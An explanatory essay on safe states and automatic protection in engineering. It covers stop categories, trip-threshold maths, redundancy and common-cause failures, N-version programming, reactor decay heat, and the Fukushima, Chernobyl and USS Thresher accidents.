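# Safe states and automatic protection: what happens when stopping is not safe

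## What is a safe state, and what does automatic protection need from it?

Automatic protection is equipment that detects a dangerous condition and responds without waiting for a person. Examples include the scram that rapidly shuts down the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, trading halts on stock exchanges, and emergency braking in many cars. Nearly all such equipment responds by stopping something, and engineers and regulators usually accept this because they assume a stopped system is safe.

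Stopping is safe for a factory press. Once an operator cuts the power and the ram comes to rest, the press can stand all weekend without hurting anyone. If an airliner's crew switches off the engines at cruising height, the aircraft keeps moving at several hundred kilometres an hour, starts to lose height, and will come down whether or not there is a runway beneath it. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) similarly distinguishes nuclear power, where a plant can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, from aviation, where shutting systems down is not always an option.

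### How the standards define it

The press ends up in what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which people can leave a system without unreasonable risk, at least until somebody can take over. The general definition comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. Its vocabulary volume, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC means the equipment under control, such as the press or the vehicle. The 2010 text is still the published one, but IEC closed voting on a third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date.

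The definition explains little on its own, because it depends on what "safety" means. IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Ladkin (2008) pointed out an awkward consequence of this wording in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, but Germans kept driving, so by the standard's definition German roads were safe, as were every other country's. Whether a state is safe in this sense depends on a judgement about how much remaining risk people will accept, so an instrument cannot measure it as a physical property.

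According to the note under the definition, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on its way from danger to the final safe state. Some safe states also exist only while something keeps controlling the equipment, whether for a short time or indefinitely. A crane that holds its load in the air by motor power is in such a state.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), from an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, quotes ISO 26262's definition of a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". A vehicle can still be moving in such a mode, so a slow drive to the hard shoulder might qualify. But the words "in case of a failure" exclude a car whose parts all work while the traffic around it becomes dangerous.

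The vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), also defines "emergency operation". A car can enter it when it cannot reach a safe state directly, cannot reach one in time, or cannot stay in one, and can remain in it until it can. Designers set a maximum time for this, because a condition too risky to remain in may still be acceptable briefly.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

In a fail-safe design, a detected failure puts the system in a safe state, usually by stopping it. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006) gives the example of the old railway semaphore, which goes to "stop" if its cable breaks. Air brakes follow the same principle. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst line applies them. Neither device needs a computer to detect the failure. Leveson calls such safeguards passive and prefers them to active ones, which have to detect a hazard and then correct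 it, though passive safeguards leave the designer less freedom and are not always feasible.

A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous. Koopman and Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, place vehicles on a spectrum from those that can shut down to those that must keep working. Shutting down works well for lifts and trains. A car whose engine stalls is safe much of the time, but not if it stalls while accelerating onto a highway with no shoulder. Aircraft are at the far end, because they must keep flying long enough to land at a diversion airport.

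The two kinds of design can be combined, because a system that keeps operating after a failure can be built from parts that shut down when they fail. Koopman and Wagner point out that most aircraft components shut themselves down when they go wrong and spare ones keep the aircraft flying, which is one reason airliners have at least two jet engines. Spacecraft engineers have used both approaches too. Mobility Engineering's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) describes a "safe mode", in which the craft does itself as little damage as possible while people on the ground work out a remedy, and backup thrusters that take over from faulty ones. Leveson lists redundancy and crew procedures under "fail-safe design in aviation", so "fail-safe" in that industry covers much of what others would call fail-operational.

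IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the standard's first edition, granted that "fail safe" may have value where the failure modes are well defined and the complexity is fairly low, but judged the concept inappropriate for the full range of systems the standard covers. The 2010 edition still does not use the concept explicitly, but it accepts designers who do, provided they meet the relevant clauses. The 1997 objection still has force, because an engineer can list the few ways a signal cable can fail and check where each leaves the arm, but nobody can draw up such a list for a large program.

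### The parts of a protective reflex

A protective reflex responds automatically to a simple trigger, faster than a person could decide. It consists of a sensor, a threshold, a fixed action and the resulting state of the system. In an example from ISO, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, it treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state.

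The reflex does not establish which sensor is wrong, or whether anything is too hot. It also misses any fault that throws both sensors off by about the same amount, because the difference then stays below five degrees. Engineers call it a trip when such a reflex fires, and a false trip when it fires without real danger.

How fast automatic protection must act depends on the system. Torres-Pomales (2015), in *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems*, uses the term "time to criticality" for the interval between a failure and the moment when the user or the surroundings reach an unsafe state. For a car with electronic steering and no mechanical link, he cites a design requirement that steering be lost for at most 50 milliseconds, which is too short for any driver to react. In slower systems, an operator may have enough time to correct the problem by hand.

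Designers often build automatic protection to act when an expected signal stops. A watchdog timer, for instance, is a clock that a computer must keep restarting. If the computer hangs, the clock runs out and triggers the protective action. Leveson describes similar shutdown software for nuclear plants, in which variables default to the "trip" position and leave it only through a deliberate change. These designs depend on an engineer having already chosen the right action and worked out whatever the system does not work out at the moment of the trip.

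### Why a reflex may act without asking

Reactor scrams, trading halts and emergency braking are technically very different, but the case for letting them happen without human approval is much the same. It rests on the following premises.

1. Some dangers grow faster than a person can recognise them and decide what to do.
2. A trigger simple enough to beat them will sometimes fire when there is no danger.
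3. The action leaves the system in a safe state, whether or not the danger was real.
4. A false trip therefore costs time, output or money, sometimes a good deal of it, but it does not put anyone in danger.

The conclusion is that automatic protection may act first and people may investigate afterwards. Few engineers would dispute the first premise. Koopman and Wagner illustrate the second with a pedestrian detector. It seems exceedingly difficult to build one that almost never misses a child without also causing far too many stops at empty crossings. The third premise remains to be examined, and the fourth depends on it.

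The words "whether or not" are essential to it. A correct trip only has to do less harm than the accident it prevents, and blowing up a rocket that has veered off course can meet that condition. A false trip does damage without preventing an accident. Leveson uses the rocket as an example of protection that must do more than shut the system down. She adds that such equipment may itself do harm, and mentions that nobody should accidentally set off the emergency destruct facility of a French weather balloon.

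Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because their safety depends on their not working. In Leveson's account, detonation therefore requires an unambiguous sign of human intent, sent as a signal so complex that an abnormal environment is unlikely to produce it by chance. This design and a train that stops when one cable breaks both follow the rule that safe states should be easy to enter and hazardous states hard to enter.

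Leveson also notes that moving a system to safety "requires existence of a safe state" and a warning early enough to leave time between detecting the hazard and the loss. If designers cannot provide a safe state, the hazard detectors must have ultra-high reliability. A safe state lets a designer set the trip threshold low and tolerate a crude sensor. Without one, false trips do damage as well as missed ones, so the sensor must avoid both. Engineers can add equipment to test the detectors, but Leveson warns that the added complexity makes the protection less likely to work when needed.

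The idea that a safety-critical system should either operate properly or not operate at all makes sense for a single aircraft computer, but not for the whole aircraft. Torres-Pomales puts it forward in a NASA memorandum on aircraft computers. If a faulty computer shuts down, a healthy one can take over, but if it keeps sending data, it may mislead everything connected to it. The aircraft itself has no backup that can take over in flight.

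### Off, stopped and safe

Machine builders have had to distinguish three kinds of stop that everyday speech treats as one. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines them as stop categories 0, 1 and 2, which Schneider Electric explains by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately and its motion dies away uncontrolled. In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the drives bring the machine to a halt, then goes off. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

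A machine in a category 0 stop loses power before it stops moving. If a heavy flywheel drives the factory press, for example, the wheel keeps turning after the motor loses power. Category 1 leaves the power on while the machine stops, because the motors are often the best brakes available. In ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* instructions for an industrial robot, the servo motors have about one second to stop the arm before the power goes off.

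After a category 2 stop, a machine is stationary but still powered. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a robot arm that halts on its planned path with its drives still live. This makes it easy to resume work, but a live drive can move again. According to wenglor's *Stop Category* page, a category 2 stop is for changing operating modes and may not be used as a shutdown in the event of danger.

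Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* specifies that a single person triggers the red emergency button by hand, so the button is not itself automatic protection. The stop button that the EU AI Act mentions for high-risk AI systems is also meant for a person to press. The same stop categories also apply when a sensor triggers the stop, as with the presence detectors that ABB connects to its robot's protective inputs.

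None of the categories guarantees safety, because they describe a machine's power and motion but not its surroundings. The car stalled on a highway is off and has stopped, but its passengers are in danger. Cutting the power could also cause damage, so Leveson describes a protection stop, which shuts a machine down immediately but not necessarily by cutting its power. In a production stop, the machine finishes its current task first.

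### Four conditions

The third premise of the argument is therefore too general to test as it stands. It holds for a system only if the safe state meets four conditions.

- It must be known in advance. This fails when the right state depends on something the sensor does not measure, as when a valve ought to fail open in one stage of a chemical process and closed in the next.
- It must be reachable from where the system is. This fails when an automated car, following too closely for human reflexes, returns the brakes to its driver just as the brake lights ahead come on.
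- It must last until help arrives. This fails when a stopped robot arm is holding up a load by motor power and the supply gives out.
- It must be safe for others as well as for the system. This fails when a generator disconnects to save itself and its neighbours have to carry a load they cannot bear.

The engineering literature already covers parts of this list. Leveson notes that a process may have several safe states depending on its conditions, which bears on the first item, and ISO's clause on emergency operation covers cases where a car cannot reach a safe state in time or cannot maintain it. The fourth item is the easiest to overlook. IEC counts injury to any person as harm, along with damage to property and the environment, but it defines the safe state as a state of the equipment. An analyst who looks only at the equipment would find the disconnected generator undamaged and could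 miss harm to people who need its power.

The press meets all four conditions, so people in a press shop have little reason to think about them. The airliner with its engines off has a known safe state, which is standing on a runway, but whether the crew can reach it depends on height and distance. The glide lasts only minutes, and there may be a town underneath.

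## Why does a safe state let protection be fast and simple?

A false trip in a press shop loses a few minutes of output, but one that shut down an airliner's engines in flight could kill everyone on board. The more harm a false trip can do, the more certain a fault must be before the equipment acts, so the equipment has to measure more and takes longer to respond.

### How sure must a system be before it trips?

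Let C be the cost of a false trip, L the cost of missing a real danger, and p the probability, judged from the sensor readings, that the danger is real. Tripping wastes C if there is no danger, which comes to (1 − p)C on average. Holding off loses L if there is one, or pL on average. Tripping is the cheaper choice when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, and rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the loss from failing to trip when the danger is real, L, is 1,000. If a false trip leads to a safe state and causes a loss of only 1, the system should trip as soon as the probability of danger passes about 0.1%. If stopping is itself dangerous and a false trip causes a loss of 500, the system should wait until the probability passes about 33%.

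At the 0.1% threshold, there are about 1,000 false trips for every correct one, and together they cause as much loss as the accident that the correct one prevents. If each false trip caused a loss of 500, the total would be 500,000 to avoid a loss of 1,000.

The higher threshold also requires much stronger evidence. Suppose the danger is present at one moment in 100,000, and a certain sensor reading is 200 times as likely during danger as during normal operation. One such reading raises the probability of danger to about 0.2%, which is enough for the lower threshold. A second, independent reading raises it to about 29%, which is still below the higher threshold of 33%, so the system needs a third. Three thermometers beside the same steam leak would not provide independent readings, because the leak would make them all wrong together.

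A crude, sensitive trigger is therefore good enough when a system has a safe state. Without a safe state, the system has to diagnose the fault, which takes time and a competent person or program. The car with electronic steering has a limit of 50 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for diagnosis.

The formula works only if the designer knows the costs, and C can change from one minute to the next. A car that brakes for no reason on an empty street delays its driver by a few seconds, but on a busy motorway it may cause a pile-up. A reflex with a fixed threshold trips just as readily in both places.

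The formula also assumes that a correct trip does no damage. Some actions, such as blowing up a rocket, do the same damage whether or not the danger is real. For these, tripping is worthwhile only when pL exceeds C. The 33% threshold then rises to 50%, and if C is as large as L, tripping is never worthwhile.

### What detection is worth

A safe state also makes failures in the control equipment less dangerous. Suppose a single control channel, the complete chain from sensor to output, fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Suppose also that its self-checks catch 99% of failures. If every detected failure leads to a safe state, only the undetected 1% are dangerous, and the chance of a dangerous failure is about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Without a safe state, detection alone does not help, and the same hardware has about a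 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure.

*Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) cites definitions of safety as the probability that an output is either correct or detectably wrong, and of reliability as the probability that it is correct. By these definitions, the channel above would be 99.999% safe and 99.9% reliable. The safety figure is meaningful only if the channel can shut down harmlessly once it detects an error.

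Equipment with a safe state does not have to identify which part has failed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that each compare the results of two separately written programs. Swedish State Railways used one to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The other operates the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. If the two outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a delay, and backup procedures let the crew fly on and land.

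If the function has to continue, two channels are not enough, because a disagreement between them does not show which one to follow. Designers therefore add a third channel and use the majority result. The system then fails only if at least two channels fail. Each of the three possible pairs has a one in a million chance of failing on the same flight, so the chance of a dangerous failure is about 3 in a million. That is lower than for the single channel with a safe state, but this design needs three times the equipment and a voting device, whose own failures are left out of this calculation.

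How many failures a system must survive depends on how long the aircraft needs it. According to Hitt and Mulcare, automatic landing equipment on civil airliners typically has to keep working after any single failure. Fly-by-wire controls, which carry the pilot's commands electronically throughout the flight, typically have to survive two failures.

An airliner's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away, and the spare channels have to last until it lands. Koopman (2014) points out in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* that a crew must learn of a first engine failure immediately, so that they can divert before the second engine fails. The same applies to the three channels. If the crew always lands within an hour of the first failure, the danger falls from 3 in a million to about 0.6 in a million, because the remaining two channels have so little time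 to fail.

### Failures that hit every channel

All these figures for three channels assume that the channels fail independently. In Koopman's example, two engines share one fuel pump, so both stop if the pump does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the beta factor is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause failures.

If 1% of failures hit all three channels at once, those failures add a risk of 10 in a million per flight. The total risk is then about 13 in a million, slightly higher than for one channel with a safe state.

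Field data suggest that 1% is optimistic for some equipment. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They looked for dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, which people usually discovered during a test or when they needed the equipment. They recommended beta factors between 11% for pressure safety valves and 20% for fire dampers, whereas the industry's 2013 data handbook gave 5% to 7%. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The installations varied widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

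The following table applies two of these shares to the flight example. The lower rows use data from oil platform valves, not flight computers, so they show only how sensitive the result is.

| Share of failures that hit every channel | Danger per flight, three voting channels | Danger per flight, five voting channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| 1% | 13 in a million | 10 in a million |
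| 12% (shutdown valves) | 120 in a million | 120 in a million |
| 20% (fire dampers) | 200 in a million | 200 in a million |

Two more channels make the system 300 times safer if failures are independent, and hardly any safer if even 1% of them are shared.

Shared, or common-cause, failures are rare, so good data on them are hard to collect. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses the US nuclear regulator's national database of these failures to estimate their rates from 2006 to 2020. For one kind of turbine-driven pump that supplies emergency cooling water, only five reactors had two or more pumps that could fail together. The researchers found no common-cause failures of these pumps in the 15 years, so their estimates stayed at or close to the values they had assumed at the start.

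### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation authorities ask for much lower probabilities than almost all of those in the table. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, for each catastrophic failure condition. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Over ten hours, the limit is 0.01 in a million. The probability of failure would be 300 times that limit with three fully independent channels, and more than 1,000 times with three channels that have 1% of failures in common.

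The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so it limited all system failures together to one in ten million. Analysing every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed with it and the rest of the guidance have had an acceptable record in service. It does not treat the figure as a goal for accident rates.

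Besides meeting the numerical target, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. One of its examples of a possible common cause is overheating protection that disconnects several systems at once, so automatic protection can itself defeat redundancy.

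Unnoticed failures are a separate problem, because a spare channel that has already failed gives no protection. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, limits catastrophic combinations of two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Earlier regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft with such a weakness. In one example from the guidance, a hidden failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the second failure has a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring during the flight. The chance of both is one in a billion, but the design is still unacceptable because the hidden failure is more likely than 1 in 1,000.

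Identical computers running identical software share every design mistake. Hitt and Mulcare judge that common-mode failures, in which copies of a system fail at almost the same time, have replaced physical hardware faults as the main threat to safety-critical systems. They mention a widely used microprocessor with a design error in its arithmetic unit, which meant that even a physically sound chip could give a wrong answer. Aircraft designers therefore use dissimilar computers to calculate outputs that should be the same. If the designs really differ, one mistake should not affect them all.

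### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Designers tried to extend this idea to software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to determine from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

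Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed on each of two tests.

The shared faults were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Students at the two universities made the same mistakes without any contact. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

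Voting still helped. In Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the average failure rate is 700 per million for one program and 40 per million for three voting together, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been roughly 1 per million, more than 600 times lower than for one.

In the reply, Knight and Leveson answer Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. The Los Angeles group had argued that the experiment used a casual programming process and too small a problem. In their own study, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, and that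 quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles group had not published a test of whether its programs failed independently.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by Eckhardt and colleagues, describes a later NASA study that ran such a test. They note that hardware redundancy works because parts wear out independently, which is not necessarily true of design faults. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA group, which included Kelly, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This result is the strongest answer to the charge of a casual process, because the programmers had followed a method close to the one used in Los Angeles.

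Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. They allowed that more versions might achieve a required reliability, provided engineers predict that reliability with a model that includes coincident failures. Large numbers of versions used to be too expensive, but language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. These versions may still share mistakes, and if they do, adding more will help as little as the fourth and fifth channels in the table.

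No practical experiment could show that a set of programs meets the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a single system would have to run for about 114,000 years before engineers could expect to see one failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish such low failure rates, or show that separate versions fail independently at that level.

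Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures, and which count is right depends on whether the system has a safe state. They counted a three-program system as failed whenever two of its programs failed on the same input. Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the two errors are similar, because otherwise no wrong answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that if giving no answer were satisfactory, anyone could make a program as reliable as they liked by having it abort every time. Joseph's count is reasonable for the Gothenburg signals, since programs that cannot agree produce a red light. Flight controls have to keep producing commands, so Knight and Leveson's count is the right one for them.

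## Does shutting down a reactor make it safe?

Shutting down a reactor keeps the plant safe only as long as something carries heat away from the fuel. An emergency shutdown, or scram, stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel continues to give off heat. The scram is the usual example of automatic protection that puts a system into a safe state, unlike flight controls, which have to keep working.

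### How a scram works

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split releases two or three neutrons, and at steady power one of them, on average, goes on to split another nucleus. Control rods contain materials such as boron that absorb neutrons. When the rods enter the core, the average falls below one and the chain reaction dies away.

Sensors measure the neutron level and the temperature, pressure and flow of the coolant, often through four separate channels. If the readings in two of the four channels pass a set limit, circuit breakers open. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, this cuts the current to the magnetic latches that hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in under their own weight in about two seconds. A power failure also releases them, so the design is fail-safe in the same way as the railway semaphore. In a boiling-water reactor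 the rods enter from below, and stored pressure has to push them up.

Power from fission drops to a few per cent almost at once. The rest fades over some minutes, because a small share of the neutrons come from fragments that release them up to a minute or so late.

### The heat that remains

The fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, whatever the position of the rods. In the 1940s the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out an approximation for this decay heat, which engineers commonly write as follows:

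P / P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is the time the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. The second term corrects for running time, since a reactor that has run longer contains more of the slowly decaying fragments.

For a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat and has run for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the second term is about 0.032. One second after shutdown the first term is 1, so the decay heat is 0.0622 × 0.968, or 6% of full power. After an hour the first term has fallen to 0.194, and the decay heat is 1% of full power. The last column of the table shows how much water, already at boiling point, the heat would turn to steam.

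| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW | 290 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes |
| 3 days | 0.32% | 10 MW | 15 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW | 6 tonnes |

The approximation can be out by 10% or more, and designers use more detailed methods, but it shows roughly how the heat declines. Heat output falls by five-sixths in the first hour, then by little more than half of what remains over the next 23 hours. The total heat released in the first day equals less than nine minutes of output at full power, yet it would boil away nearly 700 tonnes of water. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel dries out, overheats and melts.

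Like the crane holding up its load, a shut-down reactor is safe only with continuous support, in this case for months.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a severe earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and their control rods went in as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so diesel generators started to power the cooling equipment. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the generators and the switchgear.

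The reactors were then producing about 1.1% of full power, according to the Way-Wigner formula and again assuming a year of operation. That was roughly 15 MW in unit 1 and 25 MW in each of the larger units 2 and 3. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost immediately, and its fuel began to melt within hours. In the other two, pumps driven by the reactor's own steam kept unit 3 cool for about a day and a half and unit 2 for nearly three days. Workers eventually used fire engines to pump in seawater, but too late to save any of the three cores. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded, and the authorities evacuated more than 150,000 people from the area.

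The scram worked, but the shut-down state depended on cooling, which failed. Help took longer to arrive than that state could last.

### Plants that can be left alone for longer

Older plants depend on powered pumps for cooling. US regulators typically required such plants to show that they could get through four or eight hours without mains or diesel power. Newer designs use passive cooling, which relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of warm fluid instead of pumps.

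Westinghouse's AP1000, a large reactor of 3,400 MW thermal, has a water tank above the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. In an emergency, valves open and the water runs down the outside of the vessel, carrying off heat as it evaporates. Westinghouse says the plant needs no operator or outside power for 72 hours. Small pumps on site can then top up the tank, which extends this to about a week. GE Vernova Hitachi says its much smaller BWRX-300 can go seven days without an operator or outside power.

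Smaller reactors have less heat to lose. One module of the NuScale design produces 250 MW of heat at full power, so one day after shutdown, the formula gives only about 1.1 MW. The modules stand in a large pool, and by the time the pool has boiled away, air is enough to cool them. NuScale therefore sets no time limit on this cooling. The US regulator approved this version of the design in May 2025. In 2023, engineers at Shidaowan in China tested a different approach on two gas-cooled reactors, each running at about 80% of full power. They switched off the cooling, and both reactors lost their heat through the structure around them without any emergency system.

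These times assume that the valves open and that the tanks and pipes survive whatever caused the shutdown. If they do, passive cooling allows days for people to reach the plant, compared with hours at Fukushima's unit 1.

### Chernobyl's shutdown rods

The scram at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did harm before it could help. On 26 April 1986 the operators of unit 4 were running a test at about 200 MW, compared with the reactor's full power of 3,200 MW. Someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nearly all the control rods began moving down into the core. The automatic system would have inserted the same rods.

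Each rod had a neutron absorber in its upper part and a long piece of graphite hanging below. The graphite was there to keep water out of the channel while the rod was withdrawn, because water absorbs some neutrons and graphite absorbs very few. But when a rod was fully withdrawn, more than a metre of water remained below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorber arrived, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up for the first few seconds. The rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in.

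The effect matters little if many rods are already partly inserted, because their absorbers begin slowing the reaction at once. That night the operators had withdrawn so many rods that the remaining control was equivalent to only about eight, although the rules required them to shut down below 15. Power surged within seconds, and steam pressure burst the reactor open.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported in 1992 that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. Falling water flow had probably already let more steam form, which in this type of reactor also speeds up the chain reaction. The panel judged that inserting the rods probably contributed decisively.

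Engineers had seen the rod effect in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody corrected it until after the accident. Soviet designers then changed the rods and made them enter faster, and operators had to keep more of them in the core.

### The loss of the Thresher

Decay heat destroyed three reactors at Fukushima, but it might have saved the crew of the submarine USS Thresher if the shutdown procedure had allowed them to use it.

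The submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963, 220 miles off the coast of Massachusetts, killing 112 crew and 17 shipyard staff (U.S. Navy, *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher*, 2020). It was the first of a class built to dive to 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), compared with 700 feet for other American designs of the time, and was making a deep test dive after nine months in the shipyard. According to *Thoughts on THRESHER* (Davis, 2020), the crew told their escort ship in one of their last messages, at 9:13, that they were "experiencing minor difficulties" and trying to blow (force compressed air into the ballast tanks to drive out the water). Five minutes later the escort heard the hull collapse.

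A team led by James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued the Navy for the court of inquiry's records. In the team's reconstruction, which the U.S. Naval Institute published, the submarine lost its steam-driven generators. That stopped the pumps that circulated water through the reactor, and the reactor scrammed. The pumps could have run on the battery at low speed, but the crew were running them at high speed so that they could accelerate away from trouble.

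The procedure after a scram was to shut off steam to the engine room, which stopped the main engines. Yurso, a naval captain who was at the shipyard when the Thresher was lost, writes in *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* that the steam valves closed automatically and that restarting the reactor under the standard procedure took seven to ten minutes. The hull collapsed about seven minutes after the pumps appeared to stop.

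The submarine was heavier than the water it displaced, so without its engines it sank. A small electric motor could drive it at about five knots. The crew could also pump water overboard, but at that depth the pumps moved almost none. Their remaining option was to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. When the court had a sister ship's system tested, ice blocked the strainers in the air pipes within 30 seconds, according to Martin, who helped pilot the deep-diving craft that searched for the wreck. According to Yurso, three of the four banks of compressed air also closed automatically when electrical power failed. Closing a valve on loss of power is a common fail-safe design, but here it cut off air that the crew needed to rise.

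### The steam that the crew could have used

Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, testified that enough residual heat remained after a scram to make the steam needed to reach the surface. This was partly decay heat and partly heat stored in the plant's water and metal. Rickover's office had already developed a procedure for using this steam. According to a later U.S. Naval Institute article, he had authorised it on one missile submarine, the George Washington, which did not dive as deep as the Thresher. The Navy approved the procedure for general use only after the Thresher sank. Martin writes that revised emergency procedures followed within weeks.

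It is less clear how long the steam would have lasted. Rickover spoke of a few minutes. Yurso says later tests proved that the Thresher's plant could have supplied steam for more than 20 minutes without damage. A submarine moving at 10 knots with its bow raised 15 degrees climbs about 80 metres a minute, so it would need five minutes to rise from 400 metres. A few minutes of steam might have been barely enough, and 20 would have been ample. This calculation leaves out the submarine's excess weight, and nobody has shown that the Thresher would have reached the surface.

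The rule existed because drawing steam from a shut-down reactor cools it quickly, which strains the metal. Cooling also makes the water in the core denser and better at slowing neutrons, which reduces the margin that keeps the chain reaction from restarting. Bryant (2020), in *Did flawed operational rules doom the Thresher?*, grants that Rickover was right to worry, since a reactor accident could have ended the Navy's nuclear programme. Rickover said that the rules were not rigid and that a crew could override them if the submarine was in danger. Bryant replies that people in the fleet knew that breaking Rickover's rules brought swift punishment. Norman Polmar, who wrote a book about the disaster, thought Bryant's team had been too harsh on Rickover.

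Overriding the rule would also have taken time. According to Yurso, the valves were awkward to reach by hand, and opening them required a special decision to ignore the safety rules. The submarine's most experienced reactor officer was ashore with a sick wife. The assistant had just finished retraining, in which instructors emphasised the rules for protecting the reactor.

### What started it?

The court of inquiry thought that water probably entered the engine room first, through an opening between two and five inches across, and that spray then shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Yurso accepts this account, and the state of the pipework makes it plausible. The submarine had more than 3,000 large silver-brazed joints in critical systems. Shipyard staff tested only 145 of the old joints with ultrasound, and about 14% of those failed.

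USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* argues instead that an electrical failure came first. It interprets recordings from the Navy's underwater listening system as showing two minutes of unstable electrical frequency, followed at 9:11 by the failure of the main electrical supply and a scram. On this account, no flooding occurred until the hull collapsed at 2,400 feet. Bryant's team also doubts there was major flooding. Bruce Rule, the acoustic analyst who briefed the court, said the recording lacked the strong sounds to be expected from major flooding, and the escort ship's crew heard none either. The team suggests that small leaks and the squeezing of the hull had made the submarine about 20,000 pounds too heavy.

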